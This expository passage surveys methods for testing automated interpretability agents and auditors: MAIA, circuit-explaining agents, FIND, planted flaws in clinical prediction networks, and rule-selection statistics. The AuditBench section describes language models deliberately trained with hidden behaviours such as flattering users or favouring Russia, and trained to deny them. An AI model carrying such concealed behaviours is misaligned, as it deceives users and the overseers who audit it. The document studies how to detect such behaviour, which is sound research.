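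An agent can test its own explanations before reporting them. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, which gives a vision-language model tools for studying parts of image models. MAIA can fetch the real images that most activate a neuron, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's response. It forms hypotheses, tests them and revises them until it can answer the question it was given. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* contrasts this with earlier methods, which label a neuron in a single pass.

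MAIA's descriptions were comparable to those of human experts, both on several trained vision models and on artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known. Later researchers have kept the design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) replaces the original GPT-4 with newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the version in *AnyBottle* must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

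In the hospital, MAIA could paint the drain out of an X-ray and see whether neuron B becomes inactive. If it did, that would be good evidence that B responds to drains, but it would not show that B has no effect on the verdict, because the test changes the image, not the neuron. Rott Shaham and colleagues' scoring of descriptions also has a weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues classify it as a close variant of the difference in average activation between inputs that fit a description and inputs that don't, and that difference fails their check for descriptions that are too narrow.

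### Agents on six published circuits

The agent that Haklay and colleagues built can change a network's internal values. They tested it on six circuits that human researchers had already explained:

| Task | Example and expected answer | Model | Parts to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | "John gave a drink to" → Mary | GPT-2 small | 18 heads |
| Recipient | same | Pythia 160M | 14 heads |
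| Later year | "from the year 1732 to the year 17" → above 32 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 layers of neurons |
| Acronym | Chief Executive Officer, "CE" → O | GPT-2 small | 8 heads |
| Object colour | colour of the pencil → blue | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads |
| Box contents | "Box F contains the" → apple | LLaMA 7B | 64 heads |

The agent has three main tools. One shows which tokens a head attends to. Another, the *logit lens*, applies the model's final output step to a part's activations to show which tokens they make more likely. With the third, activation patching, the agent can test what a head contributes to "Mary", for example, by replacing the head's activation with one from a sentence about different people. If the probability of "Mary" falls, the head was raising it, and if the probability rises, the head was lowering it.

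For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave the same language model, Claude Opus 4.1, the results of a fixed set of experiments with these tools on ten prompts and had it explain each part in one pass. They drew the inputs for patching at random. GPT-5 then matched every explanation to one of the roles in the original paper. The agent and the one-pass system both agreed with the papers fairly often but not consistently, and the agent had no overall advantage.

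The scoring may partly explain this tie, because it covers only the final explanation. The agent designed sensible tests of its own. For instance, it tried one head from the recipient task on sentences about companies and celestial bodies, and concluded that the head works only with human names. The one-pass system could not have checked this, but the extra detail does not raise the agent's score.

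In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report that an agent that ran experiments to test competing hypotheses wrote better labels for features than a single-pass method did. They studied features rather than circuits and used different scores, so their result doesn't contradict that of Haklay and colleagues.

An agent that can run interventions may skip them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 31 small circuits to explain and let it choose the method. It intervened in 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model. It identified the overall task 77% of the time, as often as an agent with a built-in testing stage,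 but was less accurate about the individual parts.

Even agents that plan an intervention may not complete it. In the system with the testing stage, GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which planned weaker tests. An auditor should therefore ask for the log and check that the decisive experiment ran.

### Recall, guesswork and doubtful answer keys

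Agreement with a published explanation is weak evidence if the explaining model was trained on the paper. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit for the recipient task, without giving it any tools. It listed heads by layer and number, with their roles, including all three name movers. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terms. Its answers also contained errors. An explanation may therefore come from recall even if it contains a few mistakes or its wording differs from the paper's.

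An explainer may be able to match published roles without having read the paper. Claude said it did not know the circuit for box contents, but from a single example it guessed a procedure much like the published one. In its guess, some heads link each object to its box, others find the box in question, and later heads copy the object. There are few sensible ways to do such a task, so a guess at this level of detail could match several published roles.

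The published explanations may also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia 160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 passages of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head might behave more regularly on the sentences originally used to label it, but the label is too simple as a general description. An explainer that accurately reported the 42% figure might lose marks for contradicting the label.

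The circuit for box contents has a similar problem. Its largest group consists of 40 heads that supposedly fetch the correct object. Only 12 of them gave the correct object the most attention in more than half of 500 examples, and the rates for individual heads ranged from 2% to 90%. For one head, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt highest in 66% of cases.

### Mixing noise into the evidence

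To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually corrupted the results of its experiments on the recipient task. Each tool returned

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

where the scrambled result contains the same numbers in random order. At α = 0 Claude sees the real evidence, and at α = 1 it sees only noise. The researchers tested values of 0, 0.5 and every tenth from there to 1.

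For both the agent and the one-pass system, performance dropped clearly only when α was above 0.7. The drop shows that the explanations depended on the evidence. The flat performance at lower values is ambiguous. Haklay and colleagues suggest that Claude may have been relying on memory, or that it could still make out the real results through the noise.

A small calculation makes the second possibility plausible. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 before noise is added. At α = 0.7, "Mary" still gets about 0.27, while a random token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 gets 0.63. A reader who notices across many prompts that one of the top two tokens is a name from the sentence can ignore the other. So mixing in 70% noise removes much less than 70% of the useful information.

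The drop at high noise doesn't rule out a role for memory either. Claude may have used what it remembered to decide which pattern to look for, then abandoned the idea when the evidence contradicted it. Renumbering the heads within each layer would be a useful further control because it would make memorised positions misleading without changing what the model computes, though Claude could still make a good guess based on the task.

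### Swapping heads to test a grouping

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly change the model's outputs. A head has two separable sets of weights, one that determines where it looks (QK) and one that determines what it writes (OV). The researchers exchange each set between two heads in turn and compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

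distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and grows the more they differ. Haklay and colleagues measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 examples.

They used these distances to judge how well an explainer had sorted the heads into groups with a shared role. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its *silhouette score* is

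s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

If a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, for example, the score is 0.5. Scores near 1 mean tight, well-separated groups, and negative scores mean that heads are closer to another group than to their own. These are the averages over all heads:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | One pass, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
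| Recipient, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronym | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colour | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box contents | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping but usually worse than the published groups. Results varied considerably between runs. On acronyms, the best run of each system scored 0.30, higher than the published grouping. In four of the five circuits, runs with higher silhouette scores also matched the published groups more closely, so someone without published groups to compare against could use the score to choose among several runs.

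The score measures only the grouping, so an explainer that found the right groups but swapped two of their descriptions would get the same score. A small distance can also mislead, because two heads that contribute nothing have a distance of zero even if they attend to different things. Even the published groups scored only 0.02 to 0.21, so either their members differ considerably in what they do or the distance is a crude measure of what they do.

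### Redundant parts and unnatural activations

A part can matter even when intervening on it changes nothing. Suppose the hospital's network has two neurons that each detect any drain, and it flags an image when either is active. On an X-ray with a drain, switching off either neuron alone has no effect. An auditor who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although switching off both would remove the flag.

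Patching in the opposite direction would reveal them. If the auditor takes an X-ray without a drain and gives either neuron the activation it has when a drain is present, the network flags the image. But if the network flagged only when *both* neurons were active, patching one this way would have no effect, whereas switching one off when a drain is present would stop the network from flagging the image. The auditor therefore needs to patch in both directions and test groups of parts as well as single ones.

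Redundancy occurs in ordinary language models. Khan and colleagues had agents explain ten parts of a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. The circuit includes backup heads and parts that seem to favour the right answer under the logit lens but have little effect when changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten correctly and two partly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that was correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

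A patch may also have no effect because the two inputs contain the same relevant information. Swapping a drain neuron's activation between two X-rays that both show drains changes nothing, even if the neuron is important. Haklay and colleagues warned their agent of this in its instructions and recommended patching from several inputs that differ in different ways.

When a patch does have an effect, that effect may not reflect what the part normally does. The patched network combines one neuron's activation from one image with everything else from another, and there may be no real image that produces that combination. Suppose the network's two drain detectors always agree on real X-rays, and a third neuron, which is active only when they disagree, triggers a flag. Changing either detector alone would activate the third neuron. The auditor would see the flag and attribute to the detector an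 effect it never has on real X-rays. Critics of interventional Shapley values object to unrealistic inputs for the same reason.

Forcing a feature to a very high value carries a similar risk because it can ruin the model's text. To compare features at similar levels of disturbance, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used four strengths for each feature, set by how far each strength shifted the model's next-token probabilities. For the hospital's network, the auditor could take the replacement activation from the same X-ray with the drain painted out. The patched state would then differ from a real one only in ways related to the drain or to any smudge left by the editing.

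## Testing the explainer on models whose contents are known

Haklay and colleagues could judge their agent only against other researchers' explanations, some of which Claude could recall and some of which were doubtful. An auditor can avoid both problems by making a model and deciding in advance what the right explanation is. For example, the hospital could copy its network and alter the copy so that it never flags anyone over 80. No textbook mentions this rule, so an explainer that reports it without a hint has probably learned it from the copy.

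The test usually runs as follows:

1. Choose something to plant that nobody could guess from the task.
2. Build it into some models and leave others clean.
3. Measure the altered models to confirm that they behave as intended.
4. Fix the rules for judging the answers.
5. Give the explainer all the models without revealing which ones are altered.

An explainer that reports a problem with elderly patients every time would be right about the altered copy but wrong about the clean models, so including them exposes the error. The test measures how reliable an explainer is on models of a certain kind, but it can't confirm what the explainer says about the hospital's own network.

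### Functions with known descriptions

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 small functions for *FIND* and asked language models to work out what each one does. The models could run a function on any input but could not see its code. Some functions do arithmetic, and others edit strings of letters. The rest imitate parts of a language model by rating how closely a word relates to a concept, such as road transport, or by matching one thing to another, such as a country to its capital. Some functions also have an irregularity. For example, one gives the capital of every country except those in Asia.

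For arithmetic, the agent had to write code that reproduces the function. If f is the function and g is the agent's version, the error is

error = average of (f(x) − g(x))² ÷ average of f(x)²

for x between −128 and 128, and an error below 0.1 counts as a success. To score a description in words, a language model read it and picked which of three examples came from the function. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

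GPT-4 was the best agent, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code succeeded on 33% of the arithmetic functions and 23% of the string functions. Its descriptions in words of the same string functions scored 82%, so many were good enough to pick out an example but too imprecise to reproduce the outputs. Llama 2 often made up a function's outputs instead of running it.

The agents tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local details. An irregular interval could be only 5 units long in a range of 256, so a description that left it out would still be correct for about 98% of the range. One function stays at 9.7 and then drops to 0.7 near x = 6. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, and the outputs showed the drop in the right place, but it then wrote code that puts the drop between −6 and 0. By the formula above, the code's error is about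 0.04, so it still counts as a success.

The agent often struggled to find informative inputs. GPT-4 scored 56% on concepts when it chose all the words itself. It tended to start with words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds to arachnids. It scored 89% when the researchers gave it ten words to begin with, two of them related to the concept, and 89% again when it read those ten words and ran no experiments. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) separates the skill of interpreting results from that of choosing inputs by first giving a language model randomly chosen inputs with their outputs, then letting it choose its own.

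Schwettmann and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of abilities that an explainer needs but that don't guarantee useful insight into real models. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, but using better ones as explainers doesn't remove this limit.

### Relationships that medical knowledge cannot supply

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang planted relationships in neural networks. They simulated 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict death within a month. Ten of the inputs were ordinary clinical facts, such as age and high blood pressure, and the other ten were invented laboratory values named l₁ to l₁₀. An explainer with medical training could guess that age matters, but it could not tell from the names whether l₃ matters more than l₄.

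At most one planted relationship affected the risk of death in each simulation. Liu and Yang defined the relationships in *log-odds*, which are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) for a probability p. One relationship was a threshold, which added

0.9 × max(l₃ − 6, 0)

to the log-odds of death. Raising l₃ from 5 to 9 adds 2.7, which takes a patient's risk from 10% to 62%. The other was an interaction, which added

1.6 × σ(l₅) × σ(l₈), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

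Since σ is close to 0 for low values and close to 1 for high ones, the risk rises only if l₅ and l₈ are both high.

The explainer, GPT-6 Astra, had to write a surrogate formula for each network. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as found if it had the right direction in the surrogate and at least half the strength it had in the network. They measured the strength in the network and not in the simulated patients, so the answer key describes the model. These are the results for the full-strength relationships:

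| Weights in network | Access | Threshold found | Interaction found | R² of surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | weights in prompt | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.41–0.89 |
| 1,217 | weights in prompt | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.33–0.92 |
| 3,457 | weights in prompt | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33–0.88 |
| 3,457 | calculator | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.92–0.96 |
| 38,401 | calculator | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.96–0.98 |

Without tools, Astra also found both relationships at half strength in the smallest networks. In the 3,457-weight networks, repeated runs gave very different answers. Astra wrote in its failed replies that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned. Instead, it calculated the network's slope at one average patient and extended that slope in a straight line.

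The slope was correct, but a single slope describes an interaction poorly. Suppose a network has learned the formula for l₅ and l₈ exactly. At the midpoint, where both are 5, the log-odds rise by 0.4 for each unit of l₅. A straight line with that slope predicts that raising l₅ from 2 to 8 adds 2.4, whatever the value of l₈. The true increase is almost nothing if l₈ is 2 and about 1.6 if l₈ is 8.

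With a calculator, Astra could write code to run the network on many simulated patients. It then found the planted relationship in all 39 runs where the network contained one, even in the largest networks. It did not falsely report either relationship in the 21 runs on clean networks. Astra did just as well in the 18 of these 60 runs where the calculator hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions. This suggests that much of the debate over whether language models can read weights matters little for this kind of audit. A hospital could run the audit without the vendor's weights file.

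However, the networks were easy to probe because they had only twenty inputs and smooth outputs, whereas an X-ray has many thousands of pixels. Liu and Yang suggest that this simplicity may explain why Astra recovered local details that the agents in *FIND* missed.

### Changing the weights but not the function

Liu and Yang also tested whether Astra's unaided answers depended on how the weights were arranged. Each neuron in the middle layer of their networks computes tanh(z), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network multiplies the result by an outgoing weight a. Because tanh is symmetric,

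a × tanh(z) = (−a) × tanh(−z)

Flipping the sign of every number going into and out of a neuron therefore doesn't change the network's output. The order of the neurons doesn't matter either, because the network adds their contributions.

Liu and Yang made both changes to two 105-weight networks. The strength of the planted relationship in Astra's surrogate went from 2.35 to 2.44 in one network and from 1.72 to 1.71 in the other, so Astra was evidently not matching the list of numbers to one it had seen before.

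An explainer that ignored the weights would also give the same answer before and after the permutation, so this test is informative only alongside a change that should alter the answer. The clean networks provided that change, since Astra reported the relationships where they were present and not where they were absent.

### Making sure the plant took

A network may not learn what the experimenter intended. Liu and Yang trained another network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. The records understated this group's risk by 3.0 in log-odds, but the network understated it by only 1.6 compared with a network trained on correct records. An explainer that reported 3.0 would have described the data rather than the network. With the calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs and estimated the error at between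 1.6 and 2.0.

Before using a network with a planted threshold or interaction, Liu and Yang checked that the planted effect had at least half of its intended strength. Experiments without such a check can mark a correct explanation as wrong. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks to decide which radiotherapy requests a physicist should review. They taught three of them to pass certain faulty requests when the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. One network learned something narrower and, in that range, passed 99% of these requests if the treated volume included none of the jawbone, but only 2% if it included some. An explainer that mentioned the jawbone would describe this network correctly, but its explanation would not match what the network was meant to learn.

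Some early networks also had a fault that nobody had planted. They passed about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was naming an organ or region that the patient's file did not contain. Claude Opus 5.5, the explainer, missed this fault but found the planted one, so it would have received full marks if graded only on planted faults.

Language models, too, may not show the behaviour they were trained to have. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia. They reported that all their main models, built on Llama 3.3 70B, showed the behaviour more than the original did. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 versions built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour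 on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B. If an explainer doesn't report flattery in a model that flatters no more than the original, it hasn't necessarily missed anything.

### Flaws planted in models of stroke patients

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, moved from simulated patients to the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in the 1990s. They trained four kinds of model on the patients who joined first, once to predict death within six months and once to predict death or dependency. This gave eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each by adding a term to the model's log-odds:

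flawed output = clean output + flaw

Adding the flaw to the output removes any doubt about whether the model learned it. Each copy had one of three kinds of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Example | Runs in which Astra found it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for one group | −1 for women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 |
| Risk factor reversed | Older patients get a lower predicted risk of death | 21 of 24 |
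| Sudden step | +1 if systolic blood pressure is above 159 | 24 of 24 |

A change of −1 lowers a predicted risk from 30% to 14%. Liu and Yang reversed a risk factor by subtracting twice its effect, so an effect of +0.8 became −0.8.

Astra could query each model's predictions through a calculator but could not see inside the model. Before the first run, Liu and Yang discovered that the calculator's error messages exposed the layer that added the flaw, and they fixed this. They also gave Astra the same prompt for a clean model and its three flawed copies, so it could not have told the four apart using only the prompt and its knowledge of strokes.

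Astra audited every model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Its three runs on each model always agreed, so they count as only 24 separate tests, and the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 80% to 99%. Astra missed only the smallest reversal, which was of a risk factor with an average effect of 0.29. The other reversed effects were between 0.44 and 1.75, and the flaws involving groups and steps all used a shift of 1. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often Astra would find subtle flaws.

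Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws without a language model. They knew which kinds of flaw to search for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, while Astra had to devise its own search and rely on its own medical knowledge. But Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of problem to report. If an auditor knows what kind of flaw to expect, a script may work as well as a language model.

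Nusrat and Nusrat reached a similar result with networks of 433 weights. Claude Opus read the weights without tools and named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. When they withheld the weights, it suspected the jawbone rule every time and predicted the opposite of the planted error, so its correct answers depended on the weights. Yet running each network on test requests and comparing its decisions with the written rules identified every flawed network, and took 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks. This check works only when someone has written down exactly what the network should do, which nobody can do for chest X-rays.

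### Looking for an unknown kind of flaw

*AuditBench* is closer to an audit in which nobody knows what might be wrong. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues trained it not to admit to. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told only to look for a planted behaviour. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

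Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chatting with the models. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool had another language model write the openings of many texts, then showed Haiku how the target model continued them. Tools that read the target model's internal values did worse.

Success depended heavily on how the model was trained. The average across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, and 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and received the stronger kind. A success rate measured on models trained one way may therefore not apply to models trained another way.

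Haiku is a weaker model, and the targets had learned to conceal their behaviour. Either could help explain the gap between these rates and Astra's 96%. Both studies may overstate how well an explainer would find flaws that develop during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas those flaws may be more diffuse.

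### Problems reported in clean models

Astra reported far more problems in the stroke models than Liu and Yang had planted. It listed 1,132 over the 96 runs, and a program could check 1,089 of them against the models. Liu and Yang had set the pass criteria beforehand. A report about a group or step passed if the model's average behaviour showed a shift of at least 0.25 in the reported direction, and a report of a reversed risk factor passed if the factor's average effect was negative. They expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did.

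After seeing this, they sorted the 655 failures into three classes:

| Kind of problem | Checkable | Passed | Present but smaller than 0.25 | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Group | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failures were small features that the models really had. Two of the four kinds of model predict in steps by design, so Astra could be expected to find steps in them. Counting only the reports in the last column, 15% were wrong about the model. This figure is less reliable than the 60% because Liu and Yang chose the cutoffs for these classes after seeing the results.

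The error rate also varied widely between kinds of report. Of the reported steps, 9% were absent from the model, compared with 33% of the groups and 55% of the reversed risk factors. Clinicians would probably worry most about reversed risk factors, which Astra reported least reliably.

Astra listed more problems on clean models than on flawed ones, averaging 17 per run compared with 10. On flawed models, it listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. On clean models, it listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs, and the first problem listed passed the check in only six. An auditor with a single list can't tell from the order alone whether the top item is serious, but can query the model to find out.

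Nusrat and Nusrat also found it harder to get Opus to clear a healthy network than to name a flaw. Of five healthy networks, Opus cleared two on its own and a third only tentatively, after the researchers demanded an answer. It never reached a verdict on the fourth. It wrongly reported a flaw in the fifth and proposed a repair that would have made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. Technical interruptions affected many of these runs, so Opus might clear more healthy networks under other conditions.

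### Long descriptions and short ones

Besides listing problems, Astra wrote a surrogate formula for each stroke model. Liu and Yang compared these with surrogates that an analyst had fitted by a standard method. They measured fidelity by R² between the log-odds of the surrogate and those of the model, using the later patients:

| Kind of model | Astra's surrogates | Analyst's surrogates |
|---|---|---|
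| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| All | 0.976 | 0.959 |

Astra's surrogates left 2.4% of the variation unexplained, compared with 4.1% for the analyst's. But Astra's typically had 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. About 25 of Astra's terms were products of two inputs, while the analyst allowed only two such terms.

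Adding terms to a formula nearly always makes it match a model more closely. At the extreme, a list of every X-ray with the network's output has perfect fidelity on those X-rays, but nobody could learn the drain rule by reading it. The stroke study didn't compare formulas of equal length, so it doesn't show that Astra chose its terms better than the analyst. Liu and Yang describe the long surrogates as testable, but not as explanations a clinician could understand quickly.

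An auditor could ask for surrogates with, say, 10, 40 and 120 terms and measure the fidelity of each. If the 10-term surrogate is nearly as faithful as the 120-term one, the model is simple enough to explain briefly. If fidelity keeps rising as terms are added, a short explanation must leave out something the model does, and the auditor can look for the patients on whom the short and long formulas disagree.

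### True of the model but not of the patients

A description can be faithful to a model that has learned noise. In the haemorrhage study, Astra listed three to eight unexpected relationships in each run on a clean network with the calculator. The networks did contain these relationships, as small changes in risk across the range of a laboratory value, but the simulation did not. Some of them recurred across networks. For example, three networks trained on resampled versions of the same patients all showed a negative interaction between l₃ and l₁₀ that was absent from the formula behind the data. Agreement between models is therefore not enough to show that a relationship is real.

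Liu and Yang tested this on the stroke models. They asked Astra to list every relationship that was not standard medical knowledge, such as two conditions that together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Astra listed 601 for the eight clean models. Liu and Yang then tested each one on about 7,600 patients who joined the trial later. They counted a relationship as holding if, after adjustment for all 25 inputs, it had the stated direction and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

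For comparison, they tested relationships from three other sources. One was a scan that fitted regressions directly to the training patients and kept the strongest results. Another was a formula that picked out the strongest interactions in the models, without a language model. The last was random pairs of inputs. They also repeated the comparison using only relationships that had first passed the same test on the training patients:

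| Source | Relationships | Held in later patients | Passed on training patients | Of these, held in later patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 601 | 11% | 103 | 33% |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28% | 82 | 30% |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% | 79 | 23% |
| Random pairs | 348 | 6% | 17 | 12% |

Only 68 of Astra's 601 relationships held up in new patients, about twice the rate for random pairs. The textbook rule for collapsed lungs described the patients correctly but not the network. Most of Astra's unexpected relationships seem to have the opposite fault, since its surrogates closely reproduced the models these relationships came from, but the relationships did not hold up in new patients.

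Any single relationship could also have failed because Astra misread the model, or because the relationship is real but too weak to confirm with 7,600 people. The test on patients doesn't check whether the model contains the relationship, but misreading is unlikely to explain most of the failures, since the interactions that the formula measured directly in the models held in patients no more often than the ones Astra reported.

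The regression scan did better at first partly because its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. Once both lists had passed the check on the training patients, the difference disappeared, but Astra's list added little to the scan's. If each relationship is counted once per outcome, 19 of Astra's passed the check and held in later patients, and the scan had already found 16 of them. Astra may have relied partly on prior knowledge to find even the remaining three, because the trial's data are public and it may have encountered published analyses of them.

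## Carrying out a complete check

Before training any of the stroke models, Liu and Yang wrote the programs that judged Astra's replies. Auditors should make most of their decisions that early, because once they have seen the results, they can nearly always find a standard that the results meet.

Suppose a car insurer runs a network that sorts claims into "investigate" and "pay". An auditor can send it any claim form and see its verdict, but can't see inside it. The auditor also has 12,000 past claims and a record of which were fraudulent, and will ask a language model to write 200 short programs, each a rule for predicting the network's verdicts. The work goes in this order:

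1. State what the chosen rule is supposed to be true of, and on which inputs.
2. Set the pass marks.
3. Divide the claims into some for writing rules, some for choosing one, and some for judging it.
4. Write the rules and choose the best.
5. Repeat the procedure as a control, without the network's verdicts.
6. Compare the chosen rule with its strongest rival where the two disagree.
7. Judge the chosen rule on the claims kept back for that purpose.
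8. Report every result, including the failures.

### The claim and the pass marks

The auditor will test whether a rule matches the network's verdicts on claims similar to past ones and on copies with one field changed. The auditor makes no statements about the network's internal steps because queries can't test such statements.

To pass, the rule must match at least 95% of the network's verdicts on new claims and reproduce at least 75% of its errors. It must also score at least three points higher than the best rule written from the fraud records, and predict at least 90 of 100 verdicts on edited claims.

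Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, show how much a late choice of measure can matter. They describe a study of how widely social media posts would spread. With the same data and model, accuracy was close to 100% for predicting whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, but R² was about 35% for predicting how many it would get. They recommend registering a plan in two stages, first before training and again before anyone uses the test data. In the second stage, the insurer's auditor would record the exact rule to be judged.

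The marks also have to be achievable. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive. If a target model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, no fixed rule can be expected to match more than 90% of its outputs. Even a perfect description would then fall short of a 95% mark.

### The best of 200 rules

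The explainer receives 100 claims with the network's verdicts and writes its 200 rules. The auditor scores each rule on another 100 claims and keeps the best.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, choose programs in a similar way but score them against labels. From 200 labelled examples, their system often recovered the exact rule behind the data, and for prime numbers it found a standard primality test. Scoring against labels suits learning the task, but the insurer's auditor needs a description of the network and so scores the rules against the network's verdicts.

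Choosing the highest score creates a problem of its own. Suppose every rule has a true fidelity of 90%, and the rules' errors are independent. The chance that a particular rule matches at least 97 of 100 verdicts is

P(at most 3 misses) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 0 to 3 ≈ 0.0078

and the chance that at least one of the 200 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0078)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.79

The top-scoring of the 200 rules scores 97% or more about four times in five, although it is no better than the other 199. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that this upward bias in the winner's score is greatest when many candidates are close competitors.

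Many searches are far larger. The search in *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026) keeps 120 candidate rule sets and revises them for up to 500 generations, so it could compute 60,000 scores. If 60,000 independent rules with a true fidelity of 90% were each scored on 100 inputs, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one matched the model on all 100. Real candidates resemble one another, which makes the bias smaller, but it's hard to know by how much.

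The remedy is to score the winner again on new inputs. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies the same problem with noisy ratings of candidate answers. It proves that if all the ratings went into choosing the winner, no general formula can give an exactly unbiased estimate of the winner's quality from those ratings alone. One fresh rating is enough to remove the bias. But a single fresh claim shows only whether the rule matches one verdict, so the auditor keeps 400 claims for judging.

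An auditor who has no new inputs can widen the margin of error instead. For a rule that matched 97 of 100 verdicts, the usual lower 95% confidence limit is about 92%, which wrongly excludes the true value of 90%. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates, here 200, which lowers the limit to about 86%. Zrnic and Fithian note that the correction works however much the candidates overlap. Their own method gives a narrower interval when the best candidate scores well above the rest.

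Examples used to write an explanation can easily end up among those used to test it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports that delphi, a widely used program for labelling features, drew both sets with the same random seed, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

A small test set may also be too noisy for choosing between explanations. In the same study, the best explanation for 25–31% of features differed between two halves of one test set, even though each feature had only about two candidates. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that on three of four common scores, the ten best features on one random draw of text overlapped with the ten best on another draw about as much as expected by chance. It recommends repeating the scoring on several draws and distrusting the selection if the overlap is less than twice the chance level.

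### Controls that repeat the whole search

For the first control, the auditor shuffles the network's verdicts among the claims and repeats everything, including the choice of the best of 200 rules. If the auditor skipped that choice, the real rule would have an advantage unrelated to the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such controls as a statistical test, in which the score on the real model has to stand out from the scores on many randomised ones. If B of the N controls score at least as well as the real run, then

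p = (1 + B) ÷ (1 + N)

With 19 controls, p can't be lower than 0.05. A single control can expose a serious problem but can't establish significance.

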